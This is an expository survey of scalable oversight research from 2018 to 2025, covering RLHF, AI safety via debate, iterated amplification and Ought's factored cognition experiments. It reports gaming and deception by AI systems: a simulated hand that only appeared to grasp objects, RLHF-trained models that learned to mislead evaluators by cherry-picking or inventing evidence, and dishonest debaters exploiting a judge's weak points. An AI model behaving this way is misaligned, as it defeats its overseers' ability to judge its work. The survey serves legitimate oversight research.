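# Theory-led and empirics-led research on scalable oversight, 2018 to 2025

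## What scalable oversight is, and the two ways of studying it

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably check unaided. Developers rely on human judgement to train AI systems, so a system can learn to do a task well only to the extent that someone or something can tell good work from bad. This becomes harder as systems take on longer and more specialised work. Since 2018, researchers have studied the problem in two ways. Some prove what a method of supervision would achieve under idealised assumptions, and others test methods with real people and models.

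### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Scalable oversight aims to extend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to produce behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The robot starts by moving at random. Every so often, a person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the robot trains to maximise the predicted reward.

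The link between choices and rewards is a short formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, each summed over the length of the clip, then

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two clips with equal rewards each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a clip's chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment, and teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time. For a chatbot, the person compares two written answers instead of two clips, but the method is otherwise the same.

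The reward model also copies the person's mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. Because the researchers noticed the problem, they could fix it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

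A legal contract is a harder case. Suppose a model drafts hundred-page supply contracts and a lay reader grades them. She can tell whether a draft is readable and names the right parties, but not that an indemnity on page 60 undoes the limit on liability on page 12. If she prefers the draft that reads smoothly, the reward model learns to reward smoothness, and further training produces smoother contracts with the same flaw. Hiring a lawyer helps only up to a point. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses contracts as its motivating example. It notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but that paying experts to read every draft in full, for every training example, would be far too expensive.

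Experimental evidence shows that ordinary RLHF can go wrong in this way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes each to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. After the model was trained on a general-purpose reward model, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though its accuracy barely changed. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 47 to 70 per cent. The model had learned, among other things, to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. In a parallel test on computer programs, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31 to 46 per cent. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small even then and the question-answering task was hard mainly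 because the readers had to hurry. The mechanism does carry over, since nobody had rewarded the model for misleading anyone.

### From expensive checking to impossible checking

The meaning of "scalable oversight" shifted a little between 2016 and 2022, as the concern moved from the expense of evaluation to the evaluator's ability. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) described the problem as making a system respect parts of its objective that are too expensive to evaluate often during training. The lawyer with too few hours fits this description. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In this case, the lawyer may miss the flaw even with enough time, because the model knows more law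 than she does.

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, explained why to expect trouble. AI progress makes harder tasks possible, but it does not raise the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described the hope behind most proposals. Evaluating work should be easier than producing it, an AI assistant can make evaluation easier still, and checking the assistant should be easier again. Much of the theory is an attempt to determine when this hope is justified.

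Scalable oversight remains largely a hope. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that existing protocols would work for judging safety research. They work on the problem themselves at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Most protocols break a hard question into easier ones, but experts will still disagree about some of the easier ones. The answers also have to be combined. If ten studies all rely on one doubtful assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent studies, and no current protocol handles this well.

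### The formal tools

The theorists took most of their vocabulary from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One example is testing whether a number is prime.

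NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the certificate is to find. For example, a completed sudoku takes a minute to check, even though it may have taken an hour to fill in.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. One example is working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that the three differ, but nobody has proved it.

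Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, used these classes as an analogy for supervision. If a person can do a task herself, a model can learn by imitating her, which corresponds to P. If she can only recognise a good result, RLHF can still work, which corresponds to NP. The lay reader can neither draft the contract nor check it, so neither method works for her. The analogy raises the question of whether some procedure could let a weak judge supervise tasks beyond NP, towards PSPACE.

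Interactive proofs in complexity theory are a precedent for such a procedure. A weak verifier questions a strong but untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The verifier picks some of its questions at random, so a lying prover cannot prepare for all of them. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any problem in PSPACE this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to problems with an exact mathematical definition, and that the general result is false when the problem depends on human judgement, which an algorithm can consult but cannot inspect. Their remedy is to have two provers compete, as in debate.

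Theorists judge a protocol on two properties. Completeness means that a true claim can win when somebody argues it honestly, and soundness means that a false claim cannot win. A useful protocol needs both, since a grader could be perfectly sound by rejecting every contract or perfectly complete by approving every one. When a protocol involves chance, Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the two properties as probabilities c and s, with c above one half and s below it. If the claim is true, its honest defender must convince the verifier with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, no defender, however powerful, may convince the verifier with probability above s, provided that the opponent plays honestly.

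The gap between c and s need not be large, because repetition widens it. With c at two thirds and s at one third, a majority vote over 101 runs is wrong less than one time in a thousand, provided the runs are independent. But in its research agenda on *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI warns that human judges' biases correlate strongly, both over time and between judges. If lay readers tend to misread the indemnity clause in the same way, asking 101 of them is little better than asking one.

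The last tool, from game theory, is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Theorists use it as a stand-in for the end of training. If two models train against each other until neither can improve, a theorem about equilibria describes what they will then do. Such a theorem does not show that real training reaches an equilibrium and stays there, which Irving and colleagues listed as one of their hopes.

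### What picks the next question

In a theory-led research agenda, researchers choose their next question from a formal model and use experiments to check the model's assumptions. In an empirics-led agenda, they choose it from the results of tests on people or AI models and use theory, if at all, to explain those results. Both kinds of agenda may include theorems and data.

The slides in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented their 2023 work are a good example of the first kind. They list the flaws in the earlier mathematical model of debate. It left out the noise in human judgement, put no tight limit on how much of that judgement a debate would use, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. These flaws were in the model itself, so finding them required no experiments, and each became a requirement for the next theorem.

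Bowman and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took the empirical approach. They looked for tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided laypeople and current models fail, then tested how well laypeople did with a model's help. They tried plain conversation with a chatbot first because it was the obvious starting point, and did not claim it was the most promising technique. For later work, they planned to repeat a cycle in which non-experts try a technique, experts grade the outcome, and researchers revise the technique.

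This distinction is one of emphasis. It fits research programmes and sometimes single papers, but it fits people badly, because the same people have often done both kinds of work. The 2018 debate paper contains a theorem about PSPACE and an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two of its three authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had worked a year earlier on the RLHF paper, which is almost entirely experimental, and Amodei also co-wrote the Anthropic study. The third, Geoffrey Irving, later co-wrote both the 2023 proofs and the 2026 paper on automated alignment research, which ends with a list of experiments to run. UK AISI arranged its catalogue of research questions roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, which suits the field better than a division into two camps would.

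### What a proof or an experiment can show alone

A proof can cover systems that do not yet exist. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest debater wins against any opponent, including one with unlimited computing power, a case no experiment could test. Theory can also show, before anyone builds a method, that it is bound to fail. But a proof holds only under its assumptions. The judge in the 2018 theorem by Irving and colleagues is an algorithm that never tires and has no prejudices. They called their complexity results "analogies only" and said that whether debate works with human judges is an empirical question.

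An experiment tests people as they are, including weaknesses that a theoretical model may leave out. Theorists had argued that RLHF could teach models to mislead their evaluators, and Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human evaluation to find that this happened under standard training and to measure how often. But experimenters can study only today's models. Bowman and colleagues concede that the techniques they want to study are often unnecessary and cumbersome on current systems. Bowkis and colleagues go further and say that researchers can reliably test solutions only on models weaker than humans, whose mistakes are still fairly easy to catch.

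Scoring the results also requires somebody to know the right answers, so the task must be one that somebody can already check. Experimenters therefore create an artificial gap between the judge's ability and the task's difficulty, by setting a time limit or by using laypeople where experts exist. Experiments of this design cannot test whether a method that closes an artificial gap will also close a real one, so that remains an assumption.

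The work has passed back and forth between proof and experiment in seven cases:

- 2018: AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner.
- 2018 to 2020: iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of that model to help, and factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces.
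- 2019 to 2020: OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, and the problem of obfuscated arguments, long arguments for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate.
- 2022 onwards: experiments with language models and human judges.
- 2023: doubly-efficient debate, which limits the computing power that the honest side needs.
- 2025: prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) put forward as an answer to obfuscated arguments.
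- 2025: UK AISI's alignment agenda, which pairs theory with experiment by design.

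## AI safety via debate, 2018: a proposal built on complexity theory

In May 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that a judge who could neither answer a question nor check an answer might still tell which of two well-matched opponents had the better case. Researchers could then use the judge's verdicts to train systems that know far more than the judge does.

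In a 2019 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said the idea came to him while he was thinking about amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal for splitting questions into subquestions. If people cannot judge a model's answers, one could train a second model to explain them, but its explanations may need explaining too, and the chain seemed to have no end. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, changed his mind. If each new model looks for flaws in what the last one said, the chain becomes a two-player game, and machine learning was already very good at those.

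### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and each trains to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. As in RLHF, a reward model can replace the judge in most debates. Once the debaters are well trained, a user can skip the debate and take a debater's opening answer, because that should be the answer the debater can best defend.

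Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Stopping when the judge first felt sure would be too early, because she would choose Bali after two statements but Alaska after three.

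Alice and Bob never discuss the beaches or Alaska's summer weather. Those points belong to a huge tree of possible arguments, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater chose the reply most damaging to the opponent. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so once Bob has answered that objection, the judge can infer that her others would have failed too.

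Two rules protect this inference. A debater who changes her answer halfway, say from Alaska to Hawaii, loses because she has conceded that her first answer was not the best. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's claims. Competitive debaters are used to being penalised for leaving an argument unanswered, but under that rule a debate would have to cover much more of the tree.

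The inference also depends on strong debaters. In the interview, Irving imagined a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. The opponent should respond by pointing to that swan. If the opponent cannot find it, the first debater wins, and the judge cannot tell that the claim is false.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues wanted to find out how much such a game could achieve in principle, so they replaced the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and outputs yes or no, and then counted moves. In the table, q is the question, each x or y is a debater's statement, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

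| Moves by debaters | The answer is yes if | Complexity class | Closest training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Imitating the judge |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning on the judge's approval |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A game with one answer and one rebuttal |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | A game with n moves |
| Polynomially many | The same, with the number of moves growing with q | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

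Suppose the lay reader of supply contracts has to decide whether some draft of a deal would protect the buyer. With one move, Alice produces a draft and the reader, checking it alone, misses the indemnity on page 60. With two moves, Bob can point to that clause, and the reader only has to see that it undoes the limit on page 12. The answer is yes if Alice has a draft that survives every objection Bob could make.

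Each further move raises the game one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that begins with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. If the number of moves can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE itself. Theorem 1 of "AI safety via debate" states that, under this condition, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

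The proof takes two lines because it uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be translated into a formula with alternating ∃ and ∀ quantifiers, followed by a check that runs in polynomial time. Alice chooses values for the ∃ variables, Bob chooses values for the ∀ variables, and the judge runs the check. Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, because that is what the alternating quantifiers mean.

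The translation works by repeatedly halving the program's run. A program with a small memory can run for an exponential number of steps, far too many for the judge to follow. So Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, Alice states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After n exchanges, a run of 2ⁿ steps is reduced to one step, which the judge checks. Shamir's verifier had to pick its questions at random, but here Bob picks them, so the judge needs no randomness.

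### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting the prime numbers below some large limit. A judge can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but she cannot test them all.

For example, the numbers from 0 to 15 include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also give a count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting that from seven gives her count for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, and Bob identifies one that is.

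| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her count for the lower half | Remainder for the upper half | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 (correct) | 3 (should be 2) | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 2 (should be 1) | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 (correct) | 1 (should be 0) | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 (correct) | 1 (should be 0) | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, so she loses when the judge divides 15 by 3. Because her original total was wrong, her count for at least one half had to be wrong at every stage, though she could choose which. If she had said six at the start and counted honestly, her count for every half Bob named would have been correct, and the judge's check of the last number would have confirmed her claim about it.

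The judge did four subtractions and tested one number. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about a million trillion trillion, she would need only 100 rounds. The debaters have a much harder job, because Bob has to know which half is wrong. For numbers of n binary digits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The theorem leaves out this work because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

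### What the proof leaves to experiment

With a human judge, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The prime game satisfies this claim by construction, but whether it holds when people argue about holidays, contracts or policy is an empirical question, so the complexity results are only analogies. Irving and colleagues do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit a system's ability.

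"AI safety via debate" presents three further claims only as hopes, even if its central claim is true. The first is that at every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that ordinary training can find something close to an equilibrium and stay there. The third is that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

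Irving and colleagues knew of no theory to explain why training by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, should settle at an equilibrium. In one failure they describe, both debaters learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while. Go programs had avoided such cycles in practice, which is encouraging, but Go has fixed rules and an exact score. Since no real system plays perfectly, the debaters' behavior near an equilibrium is also important. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters there would sometimes miss arguments but would not deliberately mislead, and they admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

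### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge saw only a few pixels. This gap in knowledge represented the gap in ability between a future AI system and a person.

The researchers trained the judge, an image classifier, to recognise a digit from either four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It reached 48.2 per cent accuracy with four pixels and 59.4 per cent with six. Then, without training the judge further, they had two debaters take turns choosing the pixels. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. In the main version, both debaters named their digits in advance, and the one whose digit the judge rated more likely at the end won.

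| Pixels shown | Accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change digit | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The commitment made a large difference because it gave the honest debater a single lie to attack. In one game from Irving and colleagues' blog post about the paper, the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater replies with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. To be fair to the liar, the researchers played all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

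The experiment is a very limited test of debate. The debaters were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's ratings. They did not learn, so the result doesn't show whether training would find good play. The researchers decided in advance which debater would be honest. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, although one using words could lie in every sentence. The baseline was random pixels. A more demanding baseline would be a single adviser who picks all the pixels and may be lying, since only that comparison would show what the opponent contributes. Irving and colleagues called the experiments "quite preliminary", which seems right.

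When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes followed no obvious pattern, but most of the lies that succeeded in debate were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. "AI safety via debate" suggests that the rule against revealing black pixels may explain this, because it stopped the honest debater from showing a gap where an 8 would have a line. Even so, the dishonest debaters had found the judge's weakest point, and human judges also have weaknesses that nobody has catalogued.

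The pixel game also led to more theory. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) noted that researchers had begun to study debate empirically but had mostly neglected its theory. In their simplified model, the world is a list of features, like the pixels of an image, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Debaters take turns revealing features, and the judge updates her beliefs perfectly. A debater scores better the closer its answer is to the judge's final beliefs.

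"(When) Is Truth-Telling Favored in AI Debate?" proves that the correct answer wins if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, because an honest debater can then reveal them all without the opponent's help. With fewer turns, the debate can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether an even number of three hidden coins show heads, and each debater may reveal two facts. The honest debater reveals two of the coins, and the opponent stalls by revealing irrelevant facts. Because the third coin is still hidden, the judge remains at 50 per cent, and an opponent who answered "fifty-fifty" beats the debater who gave the correct answer.

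The halving game could settle this question even with a thousand coins. Alice would state how many heads there are in each half, Bob would challenge one of the halves, and about ten challenges would bring them to a single coin. The difference is that Alice may summarise coins the judge never sees, while a debater in Kovařík and Carey's model may only show coins. Such summaries make short debates powerful, but they also give debaters a way to lie.

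### Reasons to worry

Irving and colleagues devote a long section of the paper to ways that debate could fail, most of which concern the judge. People have belief bias, which means they rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need to rebut it with a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The PSPACE theorem suggests that once judges pass some threshold of ability, only the debaters' capacity limits the method, but nobody knows whether people pass it. As remedies, Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes, better instructions, training, and choosing less biased judges. In the interview, Irving called human flaws the most important reason for concern.

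Some debates would involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in a certain lemma, Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow their dispute to one small inference. The judge might be able to check its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy and do not claim that people can do it reliably. They write that honestly admitting a question is too hard would be harmless, but that successful lies could be disastrous.

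Many other questions are a poor fit for a single line of argument because the answer rests on several pieces of weak evidence taken together. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts add up, as counts of primes do, but nobody had shown that it works in general. A related difficulty arises when a simulation includes random noise, because a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is very unlikely. The opponent then has no single false step to point to.

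Even a simple average is awkward to debate. To defend a figure for the average height of everyone in the world, Alice would have to split the population again and again, much as she split the range of numbers. In the interview, Irving proposed picking one person at random and penalising Alice by the square of the difference between that person's height and her figure, so that her best strategy is to state the true average at once. He had no similar solution for a forecaster who predicts rain tomorrow from an intuition built on years of studying the weather.

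The most obvious objection to debate is that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Irving and colleagues agree, but found that their attempts to make the method less unsettling tended to make it worse. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would require a way to recognise honesty, and without one the two could agree on the same lie. The method therefore needs opponents who gain by exposing each other. This protection fails if one debater's manipulation works before the other can point it out. Irving and colleagues think short statements would help, because they doubt that a single sentence could take control of a person's judgement.

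Even if debate works, developers might not use it. A model may need more capacity to argue for its answers than to give them, so developers could prefer a less demanding but less safe method. In the interview, Irving raised another problem that he considered unresolved. Training the debaters takes an enormous number of verdicts, and most would have to come from a model of the judge. If judging well requires human-level ability, developers would have to align that model first, without debate to help them.

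### The experiments they asked for

Irving and colleagues wanted theory that accounted for judges who make mistakes and debaters with limited computing power, but they described much of the remaining work as empirical. They asked for more machine games like the digit experiment, simple enough to avoid language but closer to how people judge. They also wanted tests in natural language as soon as possible, and studies of how debate would combine with other safety methods, since debate does not address problems such as a system meeting unfamiliar situations after training.

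"AI safety via debate" proposed replacing the AI debaters with humans who know something that the judge does not. One debater would have to lie, since otherwise both might be honest. The researchers built a website for a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that one spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might say that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green above and below the spot, and Bob needs another lie. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

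When the researchers played the game informally at OpenAI, the honest player usually won. They limited how fast the judge could ask for information so that the dishonest player could keep up, because inventing a detailed lie takes longer than describing a photograph. They published no count of the games. A pixel also shows only what colour something is, so it cannot settle a dispute between debaters who agree on the colours but disagree about what they mean.

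They also wanted to know whether debate could lead people away from initially biased moral judgements. The right answers to most moral questions aren't known, but some are partly known. Irving's example was a pair of job applications that are identical except that one name sounds white and the other black. The judge should reach the same verdict on both. If a debater can win by using the name to make the judge distrust one applicant, debate has failed, whatever the right verdict on the application is.

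An early trial with experts showed the value of such tests by exposing a problem that cannot arise in the formal game, where both debaters know exactly how the judge will decide. Irving argued the honest side of a question about quantum computing before a judge from outside the field. She misunderstood how he had framed the question, and because she said little during the debate, nobody corrected her. This made his case look harder to make than it was. Irving concluded that judges should probably speak during debates, although a dishonest debater could use what they say to learn which of the judges' biases to exploit. OpenAI began testing human debates more systematically in the second half of 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*.

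## Iterated amplification and factored cognition, 2018 to 2020

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano had proposed earlier, gives a weak judge assistants instead of the two opponents she watches in debate. She splits a question that is too hard for her into parts, copies of an AI model answer the parts, and she combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method in detail and tried it on five small problems from computer science.

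### The training loop

Call the person H and the model X. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the name for H working with several copies of X. The loop runs as follows:

1. H reads a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H asks further subquestions, up to a fixed number.
3. H answers the original question in the light of what the copies told her.
4. X trains to predict H's final answer from the original question alone.
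5. The loop starts again, with the improved X answering the subquestions.

At the start, the model X answers at random, so it can learn only what the human H can work out without help. After that, H can rely on X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions. X always learns from the answers H produces with its help, which are a little better than X's own. There is no outside measure of a good answer, so the standard has to come from how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies.

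Suppose eight people sit in numbered seats and change places whenever a bell rings. A chart gives the moves: 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 7, 7 to 4 and 4 to 1. H may ask only two subquestions at a time, and the chart shows only what happens after a single bell.

| Round | Question | First subquestion | Second subquestion | H's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is the person from seat 1 after two bells? | One bell from seat 1? The chart gives 3. | One bell from seat 3? The chart gives 6. | 6 |
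| 2 | Where is the person from seat 1 after four bells? | Two bells from seat 1? X answers 6. | Two bells from seat 6? X answers 8. | 8 |

Between the rounds, X trains on many two-bell questions with different seats and charts, so it has to learn to trace two moves rather than memorise the results. After the second round it trains on four-bell questions in the same way, and a third round would reach eight. After ten rounds X could handle 1,024 bells, although H never asks more than two subquestions. If everything works, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, but nobody ever has to run the whole team, because each round uses only one layer of it.

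Mistakes also carry over from one round to the next. If X gets 99 per cent of two-bell questions right and its errors are independent, H will get about 98 per cent of four-bell questions right. After five doublings, the figure falls below 75 per cent unless training corrects some of the errors. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy dropped slightly from each level to the next, but the method still worked on their problems.

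### Five problems and an artificial person

The seating puzzle is a small version of the first of their five tasks. In all five, a short program written in advance replaced H.

| Task | What X had to find | How the program split the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after as many as 63 reshuffles | Into two runs of half the length | 7,000 |
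| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | Into the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to a connected group of points | Into finding a point on the way to the label, then asking for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Into finding the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
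| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern | Into the sums with the first blank set to 0 and to 1 | 10,000 |

Because a real person's time would be expensive, a second model learned to imitate the program's choices and produced the training data for X. Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only the thousands of demonstrations in the table, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, because showing how to split a question is much simpler than solving it.

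Christiano and colleagues hoped at most to match supervised learning, since amplification is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the correct answers. The program that split the questions always had a good way to split them, and they write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They also chose the training questions to include every subquestion, which would be much harder to do for questions about economic policy. Like a theorem, the experiment assumed that people can decompose the tasks and checked that the rest of the method worked under that assumption.

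### How amplification relates to debate

Debate and amplification both rely on a tree of questions and subquestions. Suppose Alice claims to know where someone sits after 1,024 bells. A debate can test her claim with the halving game, in which Bob disputes only one half at each stage. In amplification, H asks about both halves. A separate copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas in a debate the subquestions go to a debater who is already committed to an answer to the main question. Christiano and colleagues call this the largest conceptual difference between the two methods.

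With perfect play, the two methods can solve the same problems. Take a formula with n alternating quantifiers over true-or-false variables, the standard hard problem for PSPACE. H sets the first variable to true and then to false, and asks a copy of X about each of the two shorter formulas. If the quantifier is "there is", she answers yes when either copy does, and if it is "for every", only when both do. After n splits no variables are left, and H can check the result herself. So an H who runs in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE if her assistants are perfect, as the debate judge can. She can't decide problems outside PSPACE with a tree of polynomial depth and messages of polynomial length, because a computer could work through the tree one branch at a time, reusing its memory.

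The equivalence disappears once the models make mistakes. If a copy of X gives H a wrong subanswer, no other participant has a reason to point it out, whereas in debate Bob wins by doing so. But a model that learns by imitating H's answers gets no reward for persuading her, so this form of amplification avoids the most obvious objection to debate.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a closely related method, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* in November 2018. It extends RLHF by giving the evaluator help from models trained earlier in the same way. For example, someone judging a system that writes fantasy novels might have one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check whether the characters are consistent. Each assistant has a narrower job, which is easier for the person to evaluate. Leike and colleagues describe the method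 as a form of amplification that trains on rewards instead of imitation.

The paper presents the method as an engineering programme. Most of it describes obstacles that developers should expect, such as systems that score well without doing the task, and possible remedies to test for each. The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, and that the judging can be divided among assistants. Like amplification, it depends on how well thinking can be divided.

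### Factored cognition

This claim is called the factored cognition hypothesis. Its strict form requires that whoever works on one piece of the thinking sees only that piece. Ought, a non-profit research organisation whose donors included Christiano, set out to test the hypothesis with people because the language models of the time could not do the work.

Theory can show that small steps can, in principle, add up to any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering system that remembers how a person has split earlier questions. Ought (2018) reports that after he had worked through two tiny examples by hand, the system could run any program in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. But a person who carries out the steps of a program she does not understand contributes none of the judgement she was involved to provide. So it matters more whether people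 can find ways to split a question that make sense to them.

The supply contract from earlier shows why this is difficult. Assistants who each read only one page would find an ordinary limit on liability on page 12 and an ordinary indemnity on page 60. Somebody has to think to ask whether anything elsewhere in the contract undoes the limit, and the method is meant for readers who, unlike a lawyer, might not ask.

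### Ought's experiments with people

In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one small part of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass subquestions to others. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least an hour or two, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought participants could learn to solve this kind of question reliably, but that the experiments had probably not reached the hard part of factored cognition.

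Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, suggested a simpler test. Programmers would take turns on a mathematical puzzle, each working for ten minutes before passing their code and notes to someone new. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles between September and November 2018 and solved four. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for each.

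That comparison is rough, though it looks bad for the relay. The volunteers varied greatly in skill, some could not have solved the puzzles alone, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans ran no controlled comparison with solo work and drew no firm conclusion about factored cognition. The relay also tested a looser idea than the factored cognition hypothesis, because every player could read the whole problem.

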